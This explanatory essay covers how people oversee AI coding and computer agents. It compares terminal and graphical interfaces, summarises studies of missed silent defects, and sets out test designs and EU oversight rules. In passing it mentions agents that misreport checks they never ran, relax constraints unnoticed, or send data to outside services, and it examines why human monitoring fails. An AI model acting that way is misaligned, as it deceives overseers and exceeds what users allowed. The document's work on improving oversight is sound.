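De Masi observes that three coding agents from competing companies, Claude Code, Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor, all work through a sequence of text messages. Cursor is a graphical program, but its agent runs in a text panel. De Masi doesn't take this as proof that command lines are better, but offers three reasons for it.

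First, language models read and write text, so an agent's output can be a command that the terminal runs without conversion. Second, the person can use one stream of text to talk with the agent, read explanations of what it is doing, review what it has done, and respond to its requests for approval. Third, users can make requests in plain language instead of remembering commands. A user who once had to type `find . -name "*.py" -size +1M -exec ls -lh {} +` can now ask the agent to find all Python files larger than 1MB.

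To illustrate how these work together, De Masi describes a user who asks an agent to add input validation to a web form. The agent proposes to check email format and password strength and to update the tests, and the user can answer yes, no or edit. The user chooses edit and types one sentence telling the agent to skip password strength and make sure usernames are unique. The agent shows the revised plan, and the user approves it before the agent writes any code.

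De Masi concludes that other interfaces can have these properties too, but only if designers build them in. A graphical interface might log every click, display the agent's reasons next to the buttons it presses, and let the user edit the next steps. De Masi also cites the poor performance of agents that use graphical interfaces, but the OSWorld score given as evidence is out of date. The case for the terminal therefore now depends more on how it helps the user than on how well agents perform.

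### Merit or first users

Competing companies might have settled on text because it is the best medium, or because their first customers were programmers, who already use terminals and produce text. Companies also copy each other. Any of these would lead to the same convergence, so we can't tell from it which one was responsible.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's engineers were the first to make Codex their main AI tool, and that its legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that by June, knowledge workers outside software made up about 20 percent of Codex users and were growing more than three times as fast as developers.

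OpenAI introduced a desktop app for Codex in February 2026, two months before De Masi presented the argument. *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) said that developers now supervised several agents over hours or days, and that existing code editors and terminal tools "are not built to support this way of working". Google (2025) had already launched Antigravity, which has a window for managing several agents. Its agents produce task lists, plans, screenshots and recordings, because Google considers scrolling through raw tool calls tedious. Google redesigned Antigravity in May 2026, and Gergely (2026) wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the new version resembled a clone of the Codex app. This second convergence would favour windowed apps if convergence were evidence of merit.

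The success of the Codex app is weak evidence too. Codex had more than six times as many weekly users in June as when the app came out, but OpenAI had also opened Codex to free accounts for a limited time and doubled the limits on paid ones. The app also keeps much of what De Masi values, since people still type requests, read replies in a thread and comment on the changed lines. If Cursor's text panel supports the argument, so does a thread in the Codex app. The companies seem to have settled on a typed conversation with a record of changes, which works in a terminal or a window.

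### Does text suit the agent?

De Masi's evidence on this point compares one text format with another. SWE-agent's purpose-built commands beat the ordinary Linux command line by 10.7 percentage points on SWE-bench, and agents that acted by writing Python had success rates up to 20 percent higher than agents that used JSON. These results show that models work better with some text formats than with others.

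Zhou and colleagues' desktop tests showed that coverage also matters. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) considers terminal agents only for business software that has a programming interface.

### A stream too long to read

The record of the login fix in De Masi's paper is about ten lines long, but real sessions are longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each request led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and a typical session had about four requests. At 240 words a minute, a person would need 40 minutes to read the roughly 9,600 words from such a session. The agent would produce them in about three minutes if each turn took the typical 45 seconds.

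Even a simple question can produce a long record. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test in which five cooperating agents were asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Passi and Singh point out that even with such records, users often can't work out why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

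Companies have responded by shortening the stream. In early 2026, Claude Code stopped listing the files it read and showed only a count by default, such as "Read 4 files". Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on the forum Hacker News that at launch the agent could run for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but now it often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users complained that the output was overwhelming. This was harder to solve in a terminal, because it has little space and one font size, and some terminals are slow to display text.

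Other users objected that they needed the file names to know when to interrupt. One, a chief technology officer, explained that words like "payment" appeared in unrelated parts of the company's code, so the agent could easily start in the wrong place. A count of files would not show this mistake. This user wanted to see the names for the first few seconds and then move on to other work.

Cherny replied that Anthropic had tried the change internally for over a month and that most users preferred it. Users who wanted the file names could see them by turning on "verbose mode". People who complain on a forum aren't a representative sample, but they are right that a few file names take little attention and can reveal a mistake while there is still time to stop it. A Cursor user made a similar complaint in the forum post *Code changes made when building a plan are hidden in chat* (2026), after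 the agent's edits had disappeared behind a line showing only how long it had worked.

### Directing an agent without reading code

De Masi's file-search example also shows that plain language makes it easier to ask for something, but not necessarily easier to check what the agent does. The agent answers "Running search..." and lists two files, but does not display the command it ran. Even if it did, a person who can't read commands would not notice if the command contained `rm`, which deletes files, in place of `ls -lh`, which lists them.

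Anthropic's study offers the best evidence on how non-programmers manage. A model used each session's transcript to classify the person's occupation, their expertise in the task and whether they succeeded. "Verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, and everyone else 29 percent. The rates of at least partial success were 89 and 88 percent.

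Expertise in the task made more difference. This expertise is separate from coding skill. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must apply to reconcile accounts, and notices when the script gets an unusual case wrong. The table compares similar kinds of work. "Trouble" means firm signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user.

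| Outcome | Novices (%) | Intermediate to expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15 | 28–33 |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77 | 91–92 |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60 | 80–81 |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19 | 5–7 |

Some of this gap may come from the method, because the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. The sessions took place in terminals, on the web and in the desktop app, so the results don't show that the terminal itself helped.

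They do suggest that people who can't read code can often direct an agent if they know their subject, but these people may not control how the agent works. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A lawyer who has an agent write a script to find missing clauses can test it on contracts she knows well, but she may not notice if the script also sends the contracts to an outside service. If she confirmed that the script worked, the session could still count as a verified success.

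### How the properties depend on each other

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components:

- **Knowledge:** understanding what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** being able to see and interpret what it does, including its intermediate steps and assumptions.
- **Control:** being able to direct its work, for example by limiting its tools and data or ruling out certain actions.
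- **Timely intervention:** pausing, redirecting, correcting or reversing its work before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three components. As Passi and Singh put it, a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. Observation corresponds to transparency, control and intervention are parts of controllability, and knowledge is part of human–agent fit. The four components describe what the person needs, so none of them corresponds to agent–interface fit. That fit still affects observation, because a named command is easier to follow than a click at a pair of coordinates.

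The user who edited the validation plan had all four. They knew that usernames should be unique, saw that the plan left this out, had a way to change it, and did so before the agent wrote the code. The edit option would not have helped someone who missed the omission. The same user also removed the check on password strength, and the agent complied. That may have been sensible, or it may have made the site less secure.

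A simple calculation shows why adding controls may achieve little. Suppose the interface makes 20 percent of an agent's errors visible in time, the person recognises 90 percent of those, and a suitable control works for 80 percent of the errors they recognise. The share of errors corrected is:

0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.14

Perfect controls would raise this to 18 percent, while making twice as many errors visible would raise it to 29 percent. These numbers are invented, but Passi and Singh observed that companies building agents tend to favour ways to intervene over knowledge and observation. They attribute this partly to the fact that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

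### Where the properties conflict

More detail takes more attention, and the people who are best at directing agents have the most to read. In Anthropic's study, a request from an expert typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Hiding detail gives people less to read, but it can also hide the line that would have prompted them to step in.

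A format that suits the agent can leave the person unable to follow what the agent is doing. This can happen with a long terminal command as well as with a programming interface. The agent can describe the command in plain language, but then the person has to trust the description.

Checkpoints slow the work. If a person spent ten seconds approving each of the roughly 40 actions in a typical session, the approvals would add nearly seven minutes to about three minutes of work by the agent. This is an extreme case, because most actions don't need approval. Passi and Singh argue that oversight requires some deliberate friction, and that the difficulty is deciding where to put it.

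Giving fuller instructions at the start moves some of this effort but doesn't remove it. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers debated how much to tell an agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code for reading the data. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one used more tokens and so cost more. Spelling out every step also leaves the scientist with much of the work they wanted to delegate.

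### What text leaves out

De Masi draws mainly on software development and acknowledges that spatial reasoning, visual design and multimedia need more than text. OpenAI's announcement of the Codex app describes a kart-racing game that Codex built, in which skilful drifting earns a burst of speed. A reader can see from the code that the smallest burst lasts 0.7 seconds, but someone has to play the game to find out whether it feels right. Claude Code itself now has a visual feature, a command that drafts screen designs for the user to edit, introduced in Anthropic's *Week 34 · August 17–21, 2026* (2026).

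Pictures can also help people check work that isn't visual. In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to use video data to decide when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher checked the data by plotting the positions of the two front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, there was an error at an earlier stage. This is much easier to see in a plot than in a table of coordinates.

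But the plot can look right when the analysis is wrong. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If the agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The plot would probably still look plausible, but someone reading the code might spot the mistake, so a person checking this analysis would want to see both.

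### The experiment De Masi proposes

De Masi suggests testing the argument by having the same people oversee an agent's task through a transparent text stream and through an opaque graphical replay. Researchers would measure whether people's trust matched the agent's reliability, how accurately people intervened, and how the task turned out.

This design would compare a good text interface with a poor graphical one. If people did better with the text, the reason could be the format or the extra information. A fairer test would have two text versions and two graphical ones, and only one of each would show the agent's reasons and history. The participants should include people who can't program, since the claim about low barriers is mostly about them. Each person would also need a different but equally difficult task for each version, so that they wouldn't already know where the errors were.

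The closest existing study is *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen developers each used a coding agent for three tasks that built on one another. Half had only a chat panel, while the other half also had a graph of the project, with boxes for its main functions and arrows showing how they worked together. The graph highlighted the parts the agent was changing, and developers could click on it to request changes.

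Everyone completed every task. On a test of how well they understood the features they had asked for, the typical score was 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without it. The graph group earned more of their points for explaining how parts of the program worked together, and fewer for knowing where the code was. Their later tasks typically took 0.4 minutes longer than their first, compared with 4.5 minutes longer for the chat-only group. This difference in pace was the clearest result, but it was one of many exploratory comparisons in a very small study.

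The developers with the graph used it mostly to see what was happening. They clicked on its boxes or opened their details 205 times, but made 43 of their 47 requests in the chat. The setup favoured the chat because people could paste in the written task instructions. The result still supports De Masi's view that text is a good way to direct an agent, and it suggests that a picture can help people follow what the agent is doing. Chou and colleagues also found that the graph did not make people check everything, since all eight developers who had it admitted accepting at least some of the agent's changes without really checking them.

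## How to test an interface for the three properties

The easiest way to test an interface is to ask people whether they understood the agent and felt in control of it. Their answers help predict whether they will use the interface again, but not whether they will notice the agent's mistakes. In the 12-person trace studies, people who missed errors were more confident with the newer display than with the old one. An experiment with programmers shows how people can feel and look careful without finding what is wrong.

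### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to use a coding agent to build six small Python features, such as adding up a member's charges or putting a waiting list in order. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run a set of automatic checks and could move on only once these passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

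Each participant received two correct solutions, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect. A visible failure made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. A silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

The researchers have outcomes for 71 of the 72 silent defects. Participants resolved 28 of those 71 (39 percent). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Seeing their results after the first three tasks did not reliably change their confidence in the next three.

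The 39 percent figure applies only to these six defects, because they varied so much in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking, though average confidence on that task was 4.1. Success also rose with skill. Beginners resolved 17 percent of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

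Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that all pass for oversight:

| Kind of oversight | Definition | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural | What people visibly do to find or weigh evidence beyond the agent's first output | Reading code, rereading requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
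| Effective | Whether their evaluation found and fixed the seeded defect | Resolved or unresolved |

Behavioural oversight was common, with people going beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 of those, they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk related to the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects in other ways.

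The refund error shows why activity is a poor guide. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal the error. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, but it doesn't reveal the error either, because the code handles cancellations correctly. To expose the error with a test, a person has to enter something like a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total isn't zero.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful than ratings of confidence, but only when the researchers compared each person's ratings across defects. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of that time must have gone on the repair. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably predict whether someone would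 find a defect.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people using an agent that rarely fails visibly will seldom be prompted to look closely, and the effect of each failure will be brief.

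Participants resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 percent in the second. They did extra checks equally often in both rounds but chose them better in the second. By then they had seen their first results, and one participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". People may therefore look harder during a test like this than they would at work, where they might miss even more defects.

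### A test that a team could run

Suppose a team makes an agent that works on spreadsheets such as the household budget. Interface A shows the finished sheet and a log of the agent's actions. Interface B adds a list of the assumptions the agent made. The team could compare them as follows:

1. Choose 10 to 20 tasks from real requests, on subjects that the participants know well enough to judge. Some should depend on a fact that only the user has, such as which bills they share with a flatmate.
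2. Record a correct run of each task, then make a second version with one error in it. The agent's own past failures are the best source, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Use several kinds, including a wrong figure, a missing step, a mistaken assumption, an action nobody asked for, and a report of a check that the agent never made.
3. Try the errors on a few people first. An error that everyone finds, or that no one finds, can't reveal a difference between two interfaces.
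4. Include at least as many error-free runs as faulty ones, and don't tell participants how many there are of each.
5. Change only the feature under test. Every participant should use both interfaces but see each task once, and the order should vary from person to person.
6. Ask participants to accept or reject each result, explain what is wrong with any they reject, and repair it. Ask how confident they are only after they have decided.
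7. Use copies of files and dummy accounts, so that the planted errors do no harm, and tell participants about the errors afterwards.

The explanation in step 6 matters because people can reject a faulty sheet for the wrong reason. For example, they may dislike the formatting without noticing the missing month.

Planting errors in half the runs keeps the test short but makes it unrealistic. If an agent goes wrong in two runs out of 100, a participant would have to review about 500 runs to see ten errors. A team could run the main comparison with many errors, then test the better interface on a separate group in which each person sees only one error. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands worked this way.

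Recorded runs show every participant the same errors, but participants can't control the agent in a recording. To test pausing, redirecting and taking over, the team needs a working agent that it can force to make a given mistake at a given step.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Property it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | Faulty runs in which people identify the error / all faulty runs | Transparency |
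| False-alarm rate | Error-free runs that people reject / all error-free runs | Transparency |
| Confidence on missed errors | Average confidence when people accept a faulty run | Transparency |
| Correct-repair rate | Errors that people repair without causing new ones / errors they identify | Controllability |
| Time | Minutes to a decision, and minutes from finding an error to repairing it | Transparency for the decision, controllability for the repair |
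| Accuracy in predicting the agent's next action | Correct predictions / all predictions, adjusted for guessing | Human–agent fit |
| Agent success across formats | Tasks the same model completes through each format / all tasks | Agent–interface fit |

The repair rate counts only errors that people identified, so that a poor display doesn't count against the controls. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants repaired 26 of the 30 defects they recognised through testing, or 87 percent. They could use the controls well enough but had difficulty finding the defects. But people who find errors are often more skilled than those who don't, so a better test of the controls is to tell everyone what the error is and see who can repair it.

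Testers need to compare how confident people are in the faulty results they accept with how confident they are in the correct ones. An interface that leaves people less sure of the faulty results than of the correct ones is safer, even if it doesn't help them catch more errors.

To measure prediction, the team pauses a run, hides the screen and asks what the agent will do next. Researchers have long used this freezing technique to test how well pilots understand their situation. With four options to choose from, people will be right a quarter of the time by guessing, so the score needs adjusting:

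(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Someone who predicts 55 percent of actions correctly scores (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. The choice of question matters more than the arithmetic. A person can understand an agent well without knowing which menu it will open next, so it is more useful to ask whether the agent will overwrite the formula in B7, or whether it will check with the user before emailing the budget to the flatmate.

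The last measure needs no participants. The team runs one model on the same tasks through each format, with the same step limit and the same checks on the result. The team should repeat each run because results vary between attempts. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents work, cites evidence that claims based on single runs are unreliable. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks using the screen and 66 using commands. If the runs are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ranges from about 7 points in favour of the screen to 19 in favour of commands.

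None of these measures completely isolates one property. The detection rate depends on what people know as well as on what the interface displays, as the gap between beginners and advanced programmers shows. Testing the same people on each interface avoids much of this problem.

### More discerning or only more suspicious

Suppose the team collects judgments of 120 faulty runs and 120 error-free runs with each interface.

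| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 48 of 120 (40%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| False alarms | 12 of 120 (10%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% |

Interface B catches 18 more errors. If the judgments are independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in 50, so a team that planted errors in every run would probably conclude that B was better. But people using B also rejected 18 more correct results. Balanced accuracy takes both into account, by averaging the share of faulty runs that people catch and the share of error-free runs that they accept:

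A: (0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65

B: (0.55 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.65

With interface B, people reject 15 more runs in every 100, both among runs that contain an error and among runs that don't. B has made them more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. A "this may be wrong" warning beside every result could have the same effect.

Psychologists often use another measure, d′, which estimates how far apart the faulty and error-free runs seem to the person judging them. It converts each rate to a position on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. d′ is 1.03 for A and 0.80 for B, so B is slightly worse by this measure. The two measures give different results because they are based on different assumptions about how people decide, but neither supports choosing B for its accuracy.

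The team might still choose B for some kinds of work. Suppose that 5 percent of runs contain an error in ordinary use. In 1,000 runs, people would catch 20 of the 50 errors with A and about 28 with B, but they would also reject about 95 correct results with A and 238 with B. B therefore adds 19 false alarms for each extra error caught. That may be acceptable when the agent is paying invoices but not when it is tidying a list of recipes. However, the team could probably get the same result more easily by telling people to be stricter.

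### How many people it takes

Small studies can detect only large differences. To compare the averages of two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of the scores). The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5 percent risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. To detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, the size of the improvement in accuracy in the third of the 12-person trace studies, a team should plan for about 490 people in each group. A medium difference of 0.5 takes about 63 people in each group, and a large one of 0.8 takes about 25.

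The test needs fewer participants if everyone uses both interfaces, because each person serves as their own comparison. If participants' scores on the two interfaces have a correlation of 0.5, about 240 people in total are enough to detect a difference of 0.18. Giving each person more tasks also helps, up to a point. But 240 judgments from 20 people provide less information than 240 from 240 people, since one careless participant can produce a dozen misses.

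The two identical scores of 65 percent in the worked example are therefore less conclusive than they look. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in balanced accuracy would extend about 8 points in each direction. The team found no sign that B makes people more discerning, but it can't rule out a difference.

Most product teams can't recruit 490 people to test one feature, but they can aim for changes with large effects, pool results from several tests, or use cheaper methods to remove obvious faults first.

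### Expert review and capability checklists

In an expert review, a few specialists check an interface against a list of principles and note where it falls short. Microsoft published 18 guidelines for this purpose in 2019. One is to make it easy to "edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong". Another is to show users immediately how their actions will affect what the system does in future. A reviewer could use the first to find that the spreadsheet agent has no way to reverse a single step, and the second to find that it saves a one-off correction as a permanent preference without telling anyone.

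The 2020 edition of the international standard ISO 9241-110 has seven principles for all kinds of interactive systems: suitability for the user's tasks, self-descriptiveness, conformity with user expectations, learnability, controllability, robustness against use errors, and user engagement. Self-descriptiveness is close to transparency, and conformity with user expectations covers part of human–agent fit. In the standard, controllability mainly means control over the interface and the pace and order of the interaction. With an agent, reviewers also have to check what the person can do about the agent's actions in other programs, including those it takes while nobody is watching.

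A review like this takes days instead of months and needs no participants, but reviewers can establish only that a feature exists and seems well designed, not that it works. Interface B would probably do well because listing assumptions is good practice, yet no reviewer could tell from the screen that the interface would raise false alarms by 15 points. Neither set of principles addresses agent–interface fit, because both cover only human users.

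*ADEPTS*, a 2025 paper by D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues at Meta, provides a checklist for agents. It is named after six capabilities that an agent should have from the user's point of view: actuation (carrying out tasks), disambiguation, evaluation, personalization, transparency and safety. The checklist divides each capability into tiers. At the third tier of disambiguation, an agent recognises that "book a flight" leaves out necessary information. At the fifth, if it finds partway through a booking that the airline's website is down, it asks which other airline the user would accept.

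These tiers translate easily into test tasks, and D'Oro and colleagues hope they will inspire benchmarks. The transparency tiers are less helpful for judging an interface, because they are ordered by technical depth rather than usefulness to the person. At the first tier, the agent can show its code, its system prompts and how information flows through its parts. At the second, it explains its reasons in words or code, and at the third, it exposes the workings of its neural networks. Someone checking a household budget, for example, would learn more from one sentence about the rent than from a map of active neurons.

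The tiers are also cumulative, so an agent has to meet the first to qualify for the second. A commercial agent with clear explanations but secret code would fail the first tier. ADEPTS has no separate capability for controllability either. D'Oro and colleagues want agents to be controllable, but they cover this under other headings, such as respecting the user's permissions and giving status reports that let the user take over. A team that used only this checklist could overlook undo.

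### Usage logs

Logs from a released product usually cover far more people than an experiment does, and they record real work. A team can see how often users interrupt the agent, undo its changes, reject its plans or open the full trace. If only 1 percent of users open the list of assumptions, the list can't be helping many people.

Logs are weakest on the most important measure, how many errors users miss, because an unnoticed error usually isn't recorded. If users undo the agent's work less often after a redesign, the agent may be making fewer mistakes or users may be overlooking more. A team can partly solve this problem by having specialists check a random sample of accepted results. If they find errors in 30 of 1,000 accepted budgets, the team knows roughly what share of accepted budgets contain errors, but not whether a different interface would have helped users catch them.

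### Benchmarks that include users

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark in which a person and an agent share a workspace, whereas most benchmarks have the agent work alone. Both can edit the same document, and either can send a message without waiting for a turn. The three tasks were to plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper, and analyse a table of data. The researchers tested them with 99 real people in 150 sessions, and with a simulated user, a language model given some private information about what the user wanted.

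Real users preferred what they produced with an agent to what an agent produced alone in 86 percent of the travel sessions, 74 percent of the data sessions and 66 percent of the writing sessions. People may favour work they helped to make. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The benchmark's measures of how users and agents worked together remain more useful.

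One of these measures, initiative entropy, describes how evenly two parties share the lead. If p is the person's share of the messages that direct the work or establish a common understanding, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The value is 1 when the person and the agent each provide half of these messages and 0 when one of them provides them all. A split of nine to one gives 0.47. A higher value isn't necessarily better. Travel planning had the most even split (0.88), but people were most satisfied with data analysis (0.74), in which the agent did most of the coding and people supplied new questions. Shao and colleagues also counted how often users worked directly on the shared material instead of sending messages. This direct work made up 21 to 32 percent of users' actions. A team could use this figure to check whether people take over when they have the chance.

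Simulated users are cheap and good enough for finding faults early, but they don't behave quite like people, so they can't reliably show how often people will meet those faults. The same agent design finished 74 percent of the travel plans within its step limit with the simulated user, and all of them with people, who made sure that the job got done. Ranked by frequency, the kinds of failure came in much the same order with both, with a correlation of 0.80. But failures to take account of the software's limits and resources appeared in 28 percent of the real sessions and only 13 percent of the simulated ones.

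Shao and colleagues also ran a comparison that changed only whether people and the agent had to take turns. Twenty professionals per task used both versions. Seventy percent preferred to work without turns, and average satisfaction with the travel task was 3.95 without turns and 3.55 with them. The quality of the work was almost the same. The experiment had no seeded errors, so it can't show whether people supervised the agent better when they could interrupt it freely.

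Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, let users bring their own tasks. Two unnamed agents attempt the task on identical virtual computers, and the user watches recordings of both and votes for the better one. From 2,201 votes by 1,058 people, the researchers ranked 12 agents from 2024 and 2025 on the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess. The difference in points between agents i and j gives the chance that a user prefers i:

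P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ) / 400))

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 points and CoAct-1 scored 1,043, so Claude Sonnet 4 should beat CoAct-1 about two times in three. CoAct-1's reported score on a version of OSWorld was 60.1 percent, among the best at the time, but users judged only 42 percent of its work correct. CoAct-1 can write code and call tools as well as click, and it often chose a tool when clicking would have been better. It had only 110 votes, so its exact position is uncertain.

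Some of CoAct-1's errors happened inside tool calls and did not appear in the recording, so voters saw the agent fail but could not see why. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much of an agent's work is visible on the screen.

Voters also preferred agents that asked one or two questions to those that asked none or many. Wang and colleagues did not assign the number of questions at random, so unclear tasks may account for some of this pattern. When both agents got the task right, speed did not consistently affect the vote.

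The arena is a limited test of oversight because voters watched finished runs, which they could not steer, and judged for themselves whether the results were correct. Three people who labelled the same 100 runs agreed fairly well about correctness (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but people can agree and still be wrong, as Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers would have done about many silent defects. An arena is therefore better at showing what people want from an agent than what they fail to notice.

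Its main advantage is that the tasks keep changing. *CoArena* (2026), a more recent arena, starts from the observation that a fixed set of tasks drifts away from real use as software, websites and agents change. A team that reuses the same seeded errors for years will have a similar problem, especially if it designs each new interface to catch them.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for transparency and human oversight, but the strictest apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, high-risk systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets credit. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that edits a household budget or books museum tickets probably would not.

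The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known limitations and risks, and arrangements for human oversight. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs. Much of this is documentation for an organisation, so a provider could comply and still give the person at the screen a poor trace.

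Article 14 is closer to the subject of interface testing. In the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
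- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

A company could measure most of these abilities in the ways described above. The detection rate tests monitoring and interpretation, the false-alarm rate shows whether people are judging or only being cautious, and the repair rate tests overriding and reversing. But Article 14 sets no minimum for any of them. Its most specific requirement is that, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it.

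EU lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate duty under Article 50 already applies to ordinary agents. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission names AI agents as an example of such systems.

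One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows the official standards for high-risk systems is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until there is a standard for human oversight, a company has to decide for itself what evidence would show that people can oversee its agent effectively.
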